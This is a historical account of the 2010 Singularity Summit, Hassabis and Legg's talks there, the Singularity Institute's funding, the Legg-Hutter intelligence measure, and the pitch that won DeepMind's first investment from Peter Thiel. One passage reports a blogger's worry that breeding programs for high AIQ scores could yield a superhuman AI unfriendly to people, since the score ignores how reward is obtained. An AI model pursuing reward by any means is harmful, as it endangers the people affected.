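# The 2010 Singularity Summit and DeepMind's first funding

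## The people, the conference and the state of AI in 2010

In August 2010 two researchers from London, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, gave talks at the Singularity Summit, an annual American conference on the future of technology. They were setting up a company, DeepMind, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. On the same trip they met Peter Thiel, a Silicon Valley investor and the leading donor to the non-profit that ran the conference. Thiel's venture capital firm soon made the first large investment in DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer in the same circle, invested in later rounds, and Google bought the company in January 2014. Most accounts of the meeting with Thiel come from interviews the participants gave years later, but there are records from the time of the conference and the donations behind it.

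### The people

Hassabis turned 34 that summer. He had been a chess prodigy and had designed video games before taking a doctorate in neuroscience. In his doctoral research, he showed that patients with damage to the hippocampus lose the ability to imagine new scenes as well as to recall old ones. He led DeepMind for sixteen years. On 5 August 2026, he stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

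Legg, a New Zealander, was a postdoctoral researcher at University College London who had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, had a background in social enterprise and conflict resolution and took on the operational side of the company, according to Neuron Makers, an online history of AI.

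Thiel had made his first fortune as a co-founder of the payments company PayPal. In 2010 he ran Founders Fund, a venture capital firm, with several partners, including Luke Nosek, another PayPal co-founder. He had backed companies including SpaceX and LinkedIn, through the firm or with his own money, according to a biography from SMU, a university in Dallas.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 30 and largely self-taught, was the best-known thinker at the Singularity Institute, the non-profit that organized the Summit. Tallinn, an Estonian engineer, had helped build Skype. He was new to this circle in 2010, but by December he was matching other people's donations to the Institute.

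### The Singularity Institute and its patron

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel on 27 July 2000. The singularity in its name is a supposed point after which smarter-than-human machines drive change too fast for people to foresee. The Institute's first official purpose, according to a tax form quoted in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to describe an AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way.

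The Singularity Institute's founders originally set out to build a superintelligence themselves. Over the next few years Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and the Institute gradually changed its official purpose to match. From 2007 it wanted to create "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI and a community of researchers to work on it. In 2010 it made the theory of safe self-improving AI its priority and added the general aim of helping humanity survive future technology. Its staff believed both that people could build AGI and that AGI might destroy humanity. Few academic AI researchers of the time would have admitted to either belief.

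The Institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. By the usual account, Yudkowsky met Thiel that year at a dinner of the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that promotes nanotechnology. Thiel's involvement is documented from December, when the Institute opened a fundraising drive in which he matched other donors up to $100,000. The drive had raised the full amount by 19 February 2006, and Thiel joined the Institute's board of advisers a few days before it closed.

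A prospective donor went through the Institute's tax filings and posted the results on the web forum Less Wrong as *SIAI* (2011), named for the Institute's initials. The 2007 filings show $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. The author had expected many small donors but found that a few large ones supplied most of the money.

Thiel's share had grown by the time of the 2010 Summit. Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took notes on a conversation with the Institute's staff in February 2011. According to the notes, the Institute's income over the past year was $500,000 to $700,000, of which Thiel gave $250,000, between a third and a half. The figures are rough, and a member of staff later added that gross receipts for 2009 were $631,794. The Institute spent about $500,000 a year, including salaries of $80,000 for Yudkowsky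 and $60,000 for the president, Michael Vassar. It was a very small and fragile organisation, and reported that $118,803 had been stolen in 2009, nearly a fifth of that year's receipts.

The Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation over its whole period of support, which ended around 2015. By coincidence, Tallinn's total is almost the same, at $1,631,447. The foundation's gifts were modest for Thiel, who pledged $3.5 million to research against ageing in 2006 and had reportedly given $1.25 million to a project for floating cities by 2011. AI was one of several unfashionable causes he funded, and on these figures it was not the largest.

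### The Summit

The Institute started the Singularity Summit in 2006 with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* had come out the year before. The first summit was at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. The conference was held in San Francisco in 2007, San Jose in 2008 and New York in 2009, then returned to San Francisco on 14 and 15 August 2010. Two more followed, in New York and San Francisco. In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, took over the event and did not continue it in the old form.

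The Summit was free until 2008, when the Institute began charging for registration and accepting sponsors. In 2010 a seat cost $485 for those who registered by 1 July, $585 during July and $685 from August on, according to an announcement on the blog of the Lifeboat Foundation (2010), a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival. Students paid $100 less, and anyone could get another $100 off for each full-paying friend they brought. The venue was a 1,100-seat ballroom at the Hyatt Regency.

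The same announcement describes the ticket as a tax-deductible donation, almost all of which would support the Institute's research. That is hard to reconcile with what the staff told Karnofsky in February 2011, that the Summit made only a slight profit. Most of the ticket money must have gone on the conference itself. The Institute benefited in other ways, most likely from attendees meeting each other, which *SIAI* says was probably as valuable to them as the talks.

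Michael Anissimov (2010), the Institute's media director, ended a July listing for the event with the line "The Singularity Summit is where Founders meet." He gave no attendance figures to support the slogan. The announcement on the Lifeboat blog advertised scientists, engineers, writers, reporters, philosophers, policy specialists and entrepreneurs, but did not mention investors. Investors had spoken at earlier summits, including Thiel in 2006, 2007 and 2009 and the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson in 2007. Thiel is not on the list of speakers for 2010.

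The 2010 Summit was mostly about subjects other than AI. Kurzweil shared top billing with James Randi, a stage magician who exposed frauds, and Anita Goel, who worked on nanotechnology in biology. Other speakers covered parrot intelligence, tissue regeneration, wearable computers and brain implants. Only a handful, including Hassabis and Legg, came to talk about building general intelligence, but they didn't have to apologise for the subject as they would have at an academic meeting.

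The Institute gained little respectability from the respected speakers at its Summit. In *Singularity Summit*, a June 2010 post on the blog of his charity, GiveWell, Karnofsky announced that he would attend. He called the risks and benefits of AI enormous and thought it a shame that many people laughed off the discussion, but he did not consider the Institute a good place to give money. In February 2011 he told its staff that many impressive people were loosely connected with the Institute, for example through speaking at the Summit, but that few endorsed its mission. The staff replied by naming Thiel and Tallinn, who both later invested in DeepMind.

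### How a start-up sells itself

DeepMind needed investors because it planned years of research before it had anything to sell. A company in that position raises money by issuing new shares in successive rounds, called Series A, Series B and Series C.

Suppose the founders hold 800,000 shares. In the Series A, an investor pays $2 million for 200,000 new ones, or $10 a share. There are now a million shares, so at that price the company is worth $10 million. This is the post-money valuation, the value just after the round, including the new cash. Two years later, a second investor pays $5 million for 250,000 more shares, at $20 each.

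| | Founders | First investor | Second investor | Post-money valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After Series A | 80% | 20% | none | $10 million |
| After Series B | 64% | 16% | 20% | $25 million |

The founders and the first investor both own a smaller percentage than before, although nobody has sold any shares. This is called dilution, and it doesn't necessarily make anyone poorer. The first investor's 16% is worth $4 million, twice what it cost. An investor who wants to keep the same percentage has to buy more shares in each round.

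The post-money valuation is the amount invested divided by the fraction of the company it bought, here $2 million divided by 0.2, or $10 million. Any two of these numbers are enough to work out the third, so a reader can calculate the investment when a journalist reports only the stake and the valuation.

Dilution matters most when a company has to raise money many times before it earns any. Each round that sells a fifth of the company leaves the earlier owners with 80% of their previous share. After five such rounds, the founders would hold about 33% and would probably have lost control. A venture capital fund, meanwhile, usually has to pay back its backers within about ten years, so its partners want to know what a company will sell, when it will sell it, and who might eventually buy the company.

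### Why AGI was hard to fund

In a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled that his plan in 2010 was to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. He took this plan to venture capitalists in Britain, where there were few, and "people were quite confused."

DeepMind's founders were betting on systems that learn for themselves, particularly through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error and receives a reward when it does well. Hassabis says that in 2010 researchers used the method mostly on toy problems, such as grid worlds where the program moves between a few squares, and that it was not clear whether it would work on anything bigger.

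Hassabis's example of a hard problem from those days is Pong, the 1970s bat-and-ball video game. DeepMind wanted a program to learn it from the screen image alone, without being told where the ball was or how fast it was moving. Each frame had about 20,000 pixels, which he describes as an enormous amount of input at the time. For months (he is not sure whether it was two or six), the program lost every game 21–0. Neural networks, the other half of the eventual solution, also still interested only a minority of researchers. The image-recognition result that won over much of the field came in 2012.

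It is harder to establish how AI researchers regarded the goal, because the strongest statements come from Hassabis, long afterwards. He said in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026) that in 2010 "nobody was talking about AI". He told the podcaster Harry Stebbings, in an interview that Versolexis transcribed, that almost nobody was working in AI and everyone thought it was a dead end. Taken literally, these claims are wrong, because universities had large AI departments in 2010 and machine learning already ranked search results and filtered spam. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, had spoken at the Summit in 2007.

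The claim is much more plausible if it is about AGI. Early AI researchers had hoped to match the human mind. After several rounds of large promises and lost funding, their successors mostly worked on separate, measurable tasks, and talk of general intelligence could damage a researcher's credibility. The term "AGI" was recent. Legg had suggested it to Ben Goertzel, another speaker at the 2010 Summit, who used it as the title of a book in 2007. AGI had a small following with its own conference, and the Institute's staff told Karnofsky that Google had an AGI team that had just hired a friend of theirs. Karnofsky had the impression that the experts best placed to judge the Institute's ideas were more or less ignoring them. He was asking about the dangers of AGI rather than its feasibility, but he formed this view at the time and had nothing to gain from making the field look empty.

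Hassabis came to see the neglect as an advantage. He told Fortune (2026) that he had expected DeepMind to have the field to itself for four or five years and to be able to hire talented people in Britain whom American companies overlooked. To use that head start, he needed an investor who already took AGI seriously, and there were very few in 2010.

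## How Legg and Hassabis reached the programme and what they said there

### Legg's links to the Institute

Legg's connection with the Singularity Institute began in its first year, 2000, when Yudkowsky gave a talk at Webmind, an AI start-up where Legg worked as a software engineer. Webmind's founder, Ben Goertzel, sat on a panel with Legg and Yudkowsky at the Summit ten years later.

Legg left the software business in 2003 to take a doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland. His supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had developed AIXI, a mathematical theory of how a perfectly intelligent machine would behave. When Legg finished in 2008, he won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He also won a grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation. Both awards are listed in the speaker's biography for *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial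 intelligence*, a seminar he gave at the Oxford Martin School on 10 March 2010.

By then he had moved to the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London, where he met Hassabis, a research fellow, in 2009. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, one of his yearly blog posts, Legg mentioned giving the unit a talk on the singularity, with a graph of the speed of the fastest computers over fifty years. He also wrote that he had learnt far more neuroscience that year than ever before, and that it had helped clarify his thinking about the future of AI. In the Oxford seminar he argued that what scientists knew of the brain's architecture was already useful to people designing an AGI. Hassabis made much the same case in San Francisco five months later.

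Legg was also a regular in the small AGI research community. In March 2010 he returned to Lugano for AGI-10, the field's annual conference, where he chaired a session and gave a workshop talk called "How should we get serious about developing AGI?"

It isn't known who invited the two men to the Summit. The Institute ran the programme, so the invitations presumably came from its staff, but MIRI's list of Summit talks gives only names and titles. Several people could have recommended Legg. Yudkowsky knew of his work, or could easily have known of it. Goertzel had spoken at each Summit since 2007. Hutter spoke at the 2009 Summit, as did Jürgen Schmidhuber, a senior figure at the institute in Lugano where Legg took his doctorate. Hassabis has no recorded connection of this kind before 2010, so he probably joined the programme through Legg.

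The Summit gave Legg and Hassabis a much bigger audience than they were used to. MIRI says it regularly drew more than 800 people. When Legg lectured in London in October 2009 on superintelligence and its dangers, 50 people came, according to *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009).

### Hassabis on the brain's algorithms

Hassabis spoke on Saturday 14 August, under the title "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI". JPT's *DeepMind and Google*, a reprint of the opening of a 2019 magazine article, describes his first moments on stage. He walked to the podium as if controlling his nerves, smiled briefly and began to say that he would be talking about different approaches to building something, then stalled before saying "AGI". The journalist suggests that he had just realised he was stating an enormous ambition out loud. That may be reading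 too much into a pause, since Hassabis had talked quite freely about AGI to an interviewer two days earlier.

Hassabis gave that interview, the Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), over Skype while he was still in London. It is the best short statement of his thinking at the time, although it comes from a friendly outlet, since Kurzweil had helped to start the Summit. Hassabis said he had decided in 2005 to move from the narrow AI in his video games to AGI. He took a doctorate in neuroscience because he thought it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint".

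In his talk he argued against two established approaches to building an AGI. One was symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules for a machine to reason with. A symbolic program might store the statements that London is a city and that cities have streets, and infer that London has streets. It can do this without any information about what a street looks like. People have to supply every concept by hand and, if the program is to act in the world, connect each one to input from a camera or microphone.

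Hassabis thought this last connection was one of the main unsolved problems. A person can see an image and then think about what is in it, moving from perceptual to conceptual information. He told the Kurzweil Library that machine learning had no good algorithms for this step either. His examples of abstract knowledge were what a city is and how tall or heavy something is.

Hassabis also rejected whole-brain emulation, which means copying a brain in such detail that the copy behaves like the original. The best-known emulation projects were SyNAPSE at IBM and Blue Brain at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. Their leaders had recently quarrelled in public over IBM's claim to have simulated a network on the scale of a cat's cortex. Hassabis said that this method would take at least 50 years to produce AGI. He gave no calculation for the figure in the published interview, so it is best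 taken as a strong expression of doubt.

His better argument against copying the brain too closely was that the brain works as it does partly because it is made of living cells, while silicon computers have different strengths and limits. Even if scientists knew exactly how neurons carried out a task, making a computer do it the same way might be a mistake.

Some of his listeners would have disagreed. Dharmendra Modha had presented IBM's work on brain emulation at the 2008 Summit, and Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg both argued for or described emulation in 2009. In 2010 the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski gave a talk called "Reverse-engineering brains is within reach".

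Hassabis's proposal lay between the two. He wanted to find out what algorithms the brain uses and then write programs that do the same job, without reproducing the neurons, synapses and chemicals that carry them out. Systems neuroscience works at this level, studying how whole circuits and regions of the brain handle information. He said he and his colleagues were using methods ranging from brain imaging to recordings of single cells, and planned to build what they found into an AGI.

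He gave the interviewer one existing example, HMAX, a vision program from Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT that he considered the state of the art. HMAX imitates a division of labour that physiologists had found in the visual part of the brain, but it does not simulate individual cells. Each unit in one layer detects a simple pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, in one place in the image. Each unit in the next layer takes input from a group of these detectors, all responding to the same pattern in slightly different places, and passes on only the strongest response, so the program still recognises the pattern when it moves a little. Further layers repeat the process with more complicated shapes.

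The plan is difficult because nobody can observe an algorithm directly. A brain scan shows which regions are active, and an electrode shows when a neuron fires, but researchers then have to work out what computation would produce that activity, and several may fit. Scientists understood vision better than any other brain function, and it's not obvious that they could soon understand abstract thought equally well. Hassabis also said nothing in the interview about reinforcement learning, which DeepMind would soon rely on heavily. Legg's talk is a better source for the founders' thinking on that subject.

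### Legg on measuring intelligence

Legg spoke on Sunday 15 August. In his talk, "Universal measures of intelligence", he said that researchers pursuing AGI needed a way to tell whether they were getting closer to it. Tests of a single skill were no help, because a chess program could beat a grandmaster and be unable to do anything else. An ordinary IQ test had a similar weakness, because a programmer could write software that solved only that kind of puzzle.

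Legg and Hutter had been working on the problem for years. An early version of their work, *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), informally defined intelligence as "an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that acts, such as a person, an animal or a program. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) collected experts' definitions of human intelligence, picked out what they had in common and turned it into mathematics.

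In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible, but nobody tells it in advance how the environment works. This is the standard setting of reinforcement learning. The measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

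The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce and in which the total reward is never more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
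- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights represent Occam's razor, the principle that a simple explanation is preferable to a complicated one that fits the evidence equally well. An agent that follows this principle expects simple patterns first, which raises its score because simple environments count for more.

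To see how the sum works, suppose there are only three environments. In each one the agent has two buttons, A and B, and makes 100 presses. A correct press earns 0.01, so a perfect game earns 1. In the first environment A is always correct. In the second the correct button alternates between A and B. In the third it follows a long irregular sequence in which A is correct 40% of the time. Suppose also that the shortest programs for these environments are 2, 3 and 5 bits long. Real ones would be much longer, but these lengths give convenient weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32.

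Suppose one agent always presses A. A second plays the irregular sequence from memory, regardless of what happens. A third starts by guessing and looks for a pattern in its rewards, so it loses some points early in each game.

| Agent | A always correct (weight 1/4) | Alternating (weight 1/8) | Irregular (weight 1/32) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.325 |
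| Plays stored sequence | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.194 |
| Learns from rewards | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.356 |

The learner's total is 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.6 × 1/32, or about 0.356. This is the highest total, although the learner is the best agent in only one of the three environments. The agent that always presses A scores nearly as well because the easiest environment is weighted so heavily. A crude, fixed habit can score well when there are only three environments, but the full measure includes infinitely many, and such a habit fails in most of them.

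The result depends on how long the programs are, which depends on the language they are written in. Legg and Hutter define K with a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, but there are many such machines to choose from. On another machine, the irregular sequence might have a 2-bit program and the constant one a 5-bit program. If the first and third weights are swapped, the agents behave as before, but the agent with the stored sequence wins with 0.325, the learner drops to 0.291 and the agent that always presses A comes last with 0.194.

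This objection was known by the time of the Summit. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that the measure is biased unless the choice of machine is constrained. He also adapted the measure to simpler devices with a finite number of internal states and proved a "no free lunch" result. In such results, all agents do equally well on average if every environment has the same weight, because for each environment that rewards a habit there is another that punishes it. An intelligence measure therefore has to favour some environments over others. Legg and Hutter's choice to favour simple ones is reasonable, but "simple" has an exact meaning only relative to a reference machine.

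### From the formula to a test

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms, an agent may need to run forever to collect its full reward, and no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a given job. A practical test has to replace each of these with something finite.

One way is to generate programs at random by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular 10-bit program has a 1 in 2^10 chance of coming up, and a particular 11-bit program half that, so shorter programs come up more often, in close to the proportions the formula requires. The tester runs the agent in each of these random environments for a fixed number of steps and averages its reward. With enough environments, the average comes close to the weighted sum, and the tester never has to calculate K. The choice of reference machine is still a problem, and so is time, because a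 slow learner may do badly in a short test and very well in a long one. Other researchers were working on the same problems. At AGI-10, in a session on evaluating AGI, José Hernández-Orallo spoke about judging agents in a fixed period and finding an unbiased class of environments.

In San Francisco, Legg presented a working test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. The best notes on the talk are in Bayesian Investor's *quantifying artificial intelligence* (2010), a blog post of 17 August by someone who was in the audience and thought it the most interesting talk of the Summit. The test ran automatically and scored a program on more than 1,000 environments. The blogger compared these to the questions on an IQ test, but with a much wider range of difficulty.

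Legg said he had done a good deal of the work in the previous week. He did not specify the set of environments, which he said would take a 50-page paper, but he gave two reasons for trusting it. Different subsets of the environments produced roughly the same results, and a human who tried a small subset found some environments easy, some very challenging and some too hard to understand.

Both checks are useful, but neither shows that the test measures intelligence. If different subsets agree, the score doesn't depend on a few lucky questions, but the test could still measure the wrong thing. The human trial shows that the difficulty was about right for one person on a few questions. Legg implied that a person would need a long time to complete the whole test, so he had no human score to compare with the machines' scores.

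Bayesian Investor was also worried about which program Legg had used. As far as the blogger could tell, it was Monte-Carlo AIXI, a practical version of Hutter's theory. Hutter's ideal agent considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can do that in full, so Monte-Carlo AIXI works with a limited range of environments and samples possible futures at random. The ideal agent gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure by design, so a test derived from the measure could easily favour a program derived from the agent. The blogger wanted a full description of the test's environments to judge whether they resembled the real world.

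The blogger nevertheless saw a use for the test. With a few more months of work, Legg might be able to plot the AIQ of each year's best program next to the scores of some intelligent people. Any steady trend would give a rough date for machines overtaking humans.

### The panel and the missing opponent

Legg, but not Hassabis, also took part in a panel called "Narrow and General Intelligence" with Yudkowsky, Goertzel and John Tooby. Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, was known for the view that the mind is largely a collection of specialised mechanisms, each evolved to solve a particular problem, such as recognising faces or detecting cheats. Legg, by contrast, had just presented intelligence as a single general ability with a single score. Goertzel was trying to build an AGI through OpenCog, an open-source project he had presented at the 2008 Summit, and Yudkowsky wanted a theory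 of how to make such a machine safe before anyone built it.

The disagreement mattered for the founders' plans because, if Tooby was right about the mind, a general learning algorithm might have limited success, and engineers would have to build or evolve many separate parts. Hassabis's approach could work in either case, because he proposed to copy whatever methods he found in the brain. In his own talk at the Summit, Tooby asked whether discovering the design principles of natural intelligence could lead to breakthroughs in AI, which is close to what Hassabis was proposing.

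These were arguments among people who thought AGI was worth discussing. Singularity Hub, a news site about future technology, complained in its report of the weekend that no speaker had opposed the Summit's central idea. Earlier Summits had included critics. The speakers in 2006 included Bill McKibben, an environmental writer who objected to the project of going beyond human limits, and Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist with serious doubts about it. John Horgan, a sceptical science journalist, debated Kurzweil in 2008. The closest to a critic in 2010 was probably the biologist Dennis Bray, who spoke on what cells can do that robots can't. He also debated Sejnowski on whether scientists would soon be able to emulate living systems realistically, but they disagreed mainly about methods and dates.

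This made it an easy audience for Hassabis and Legg, so a warm reception there was weak evidence that their ideas were any good.

The dangers of AI were not prominent at the Summit that year either, considering who ran it. Only one of the 20 talks on MIRI's list has a title that refers to making AI safe, "Why Characters Are Key to Friendly A.I." by the robot designer David Hanson. Yudkowsky had spoken on the challenge of Friendly AI in 2007 and on "giant risks" in 2009, but his subject in 2010 was "Simplified humanism and positive futurism".

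Hassabis gives no warning about AI in his interview with the Kurzweil Library, and the notes on Legg's talk record none. Bayesian Investor describes the blogger's own fear that someone would use the AIQ test to breed programs, keeping the highest scorers in each generation and changing them at random. The blogger thought that, with enough computing power, this would probably produce a superhuman intelligence that was almost certainly unfriendly to people. The test wouldn't prevent that, because it measures only how much reward an agent gets, regardless of what the agent does to get it. Legg had spoken readily about the danger in London ten months before, and he may have mentioned it in passing at the summit, since the notes are only a few paragraphs long. But they suggest that it wasn't a main theme of his talk.

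The interview and the notes contain no pitch to investors. The Kurzweil Library introduced Hassabis as a research fellow and former games designer. When he spoke of a plan to put the brain's algorithms into an AGI, he was describing the work at University College London. He did not mention that he and Legg were setting up a company to pursue that plan.

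## The introduction to Peter Thiel and the pitch the next day

Hassabis and Legg did not advertise their company at the Summit, but they had come to San Francisco partly to find money for it. According to *Genius Makers* (2021), by the New York Times technology reporter Cade Metz, they saw the conference as a way to reach Thiel. They needed someone rich enough to wait years for a return and contrarian enough to ignore the professors who would advise against the idea. Thiel was the obvious candidate because he was already paying for much of the Singularity Institute's work.

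### A year's preparation for one minute

Hassabis gave his fullest account of the first meeting to The Sunday Times in 2020. CNBC summarised the interview in an article that someone copied onto Coggle, a website for making diagrams. Hassabis said he expected "literally one minute" with Thiel, among hundreds of people, and that "everyone and their dog is trying to pitch something". He spent months thinking about how to use the minute.

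Hassabis looked for something that would make Thiel remember him. The Million Dollar Way's *Rambling* (2020), a blog post that quotes the same news report, adds that Hassabis read about Thiel's background and learned that Thiel played chess. Hassabis had been one of the strongest players of his age in the world, so he could expect to hold Thiel's attention by talking about chess.

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), in the New York Times, quotes Hassabis giving a longer preparation time: "I was preparing for that meeting for a year." Both figures are probably rounded. A full year would mean the plan began in the summer of 2009. Hassabis and Legg only met that year, so they would have had Thiel in mind almost as soon as they thought of starting a company.

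### The party

Thiel held the party at his town house in San Francisco. Metz and colleagues describe a living room that looked out on the Palace of Fine Arts and a pond with swans. Hassabis already knew from his reading that Thiel was interested in chess, and when he saw a chessboard in the room he realised that he "had hit pay dirt". The board would have given him an easy way to bring the subject up.

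The accounts do not give the date of the party. CNBC's summary places it after the Summit, which would make it the evening of Sunday 15 August and put the pitch on Monday. If the party was on Saturday, the pitch would have fallen on the same day as Legg's talk and panel, which would have been awkward but possible.

CNBC also mistakenly says that Thiel hosted the Summit each year. The Institute ran the Summit, and Thiel was a co-founder and donor. The mistake is understandable, since a guest who went from the conference to a party at Thiel's house could easily have thought he hosted both.

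### Yudkowsky's introduction

According to *Genius Makers*, Yudkowsky took Hassabis and Legg over to Thiel. Metz and colleagues report the introduction in a single sentence that mentions Hassabis but not Legg. The financial journalist Sebastian Mallaby describes a longer series of introductions in *The Infinity Machine*, his March 2026 biography of Hassabis. As Millicosm's *Book Review* summarises it, Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky then introduced them both to Thiel.

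Legg is by far the most likely person to have first connected Hassabis with Yudkowsky, since he had known of Yudkowsky for ten years and Hassabis was new to the circle. Metz and colleagues write that all three founders of DeepMind "had a connection" to Yudkowsky. This is compatible with Mallaby's version, because Hassabis and Suleyman could have had their connection through Legg. It is less clear whether Hassabis and Yudkowsky first met at the Summit, as they could have been in touch while the Institute was arranging the programme.

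Hassabis does not mention Yudkowsky in the remarks that CNBC quotes from The Sunday Times. He explains how he prepared, what he said and how Thiel reacted, but not how he came to meet Thiel. A newspaper may have cut that part, or Hassabis may have left it out, as most people would when telling a story about how they impressed someone. The omission does not contradict the other accounts.

### The bishop and the knight

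"Instead of pitching him my business idea, I tried to intrigue him," Hassabis said, according to the copy on Coggle. He asked Thiel why chess is such an amazing game. Grandmasters had struggled with the question when he asked them, but he had thought about it as a game designer and had an answer. He said chess is almost perfectly balanced, and he thought the secret was that the bishop and the knight have equal value but very different powers.

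In the scoring system that beginners learn, a pawn is worth one point, a bishop or a knight three, a rook five and a queen nine. A bishop can cross the whole board in one move, but it moves only diagonally, so it can never reach squares of the other colour. A knight can reach every square and jump over other pieces, but it covers only a short distance at a time. The bishop is usually better on an open board, and the knight when rows of pawns block the diagonals.

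Suppose White gives up a bishop to capture a knight, and Black recaptures. The players still have equal points, but White now has an extra knight and wants the pawns to stay locked together, while Black has an extra bishop and wants to clear them away. Almost every pawn move for the rest of the game helps one player or the other. Hassabis said that "all the creative tension" in chess comes from exchanges like this. A designer would lose that tension by giving the two pieces the same powers, and would leave players with little to decide by making either one clearly stronger.

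Hassabis told The Sunday Times that Thiel had never thought of this. The new part was presumably the designer's view that this one near-equality makes the whole game work, since Thiel had been a strong tournament player when he was young and would already have known the relative merits of the two pieces. The subject suited someone who wanted to be taken seriously as a thinker, and it showed, without boasting, that Hassabis knew both chess and game design.

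The trick worked. "We secured our meeting," Hassabis said. Thiel invited him to come back the next day and present the company properly.

### The pitch

The founders pitched to Thiel across his dining table. According to Metz's book, the main source for what they said, they told him that they were building an AGI modelled on the human brain, that they would measure their progress by having it learn to play games, and that the steady growth of computing power would help them.

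The first point was the argument of Hassabis's Summit talk. For an investor, its attraction was that the brain proves general intelligence is possible, even if the founders were wrong about how long it would take to understand the brain.

A company that hopes to finish its product in twenty years needs a way to show progress after two, and games offered one. A video game has a score, so anyone can see whether a program playing it is improving. It also runs on a computer, so the program can play thousands of times without a robot or a human opponent. Engineers can also give the same program a different game, without rewriting it, to test whether it has learned a general skill or was built to win at only one game.

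This was a simpler version of Legg's universal measure, with a small set of existing games in place of every possible environment. Using a set of games avoids the argument over which reference machine to use, but it biases the measure toward tasks with clear goals and quick rewards, which games tend to have because people enjoy them. A program could do well at every game in the set and still be unable to hold a conversation or run a business.

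DeepMind kept to this part of the plan and built a system that learned to play old Atari games, including Space Invaders, Pong and Breakout. Metz and colleagues report that a demonstration of the system attracted Larry Page of Google.

The third point was about computing power. The power available for a given price grows 32-fold in a decade if it doubles every two years, and about 100-fold if it doubles every eighteen months. A learning program that was far too slow to use in 2010 might therefore be practical in 2020 with no improvement in its design.

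Faster computers do not help every kind of AI equally, though. They do not help people write the rules for a symbolic system, but they let a program that learns from experience learn from more of it. The founders were betting on learning, so they had more reason than most AI researchers to expect their approach to improve as computers got faster. Faster computers could not solve the hard part, which was working out which learning algorithm to use.

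There is no product in these three points or in the general plan that Hassabis recalled in the conversation McDowell published. That plan had already confused venture capitalists in Britain. Thiel was unusual because he had spent five years among people who talked about AGI as something that might happen. Hassabis and Legg could start with their own plan, without first explaining why anyone would try to build AGI.

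### Thiel's doubts

According to Metz, Thiel first thought the pitch might be a bit much. The talks went on for weeks, and Thiel's partners at Founders Fund joined in. By the end, he was less worried about the founders' ambition than about where they were based.

In a 2017 talk in London, Hassabis described a quicker decision, saying that when he first pitched to Thiel, Thiel "decided to invest within the first meeting". Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) quotes the talk. CNBC's summary gives a third version, in which Thiel invested "within a matter of a few months".

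These accounts can all be true. An investor can decide during a pitch, or give the founders that impression, and still need weeks to persuade his partners and months to sign the papers and send the money. If so, Hassabis was describing the moment he felt he had won Thiel over, and Metz was describing the negotiation that followed. But a founder is also likely to remember a successful pitch as more decisive than it was. Metz's version includes Thiel's hesitation, so it is less flattering and a little easier to believe.

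All the accounts agree that DeepMind's London base was a problem for Thiel. In the same talk, Hassabis said that Thiel had not yet invested outside the United States, and perhaps not even outside the West Coast. Thiel thought the power of Silicon Valley was "sort of mythical" and that nobody could build a big technology company anywhere else. He wanted DeepMind to move there.

This was a serious objection because Silicon Valley investors often help run the companies they back, by finding staff, customers and further investors among people they know, and they can do much less of this from 5,000 miles away. The founders could answer that Hassabis expected to hire talented people in Britain whom American companies overlooked. He said that they "eventually" convinced Thiel there were good reasons to stay in London, which suggests weeks of discussion more than a decision at the first meeting.

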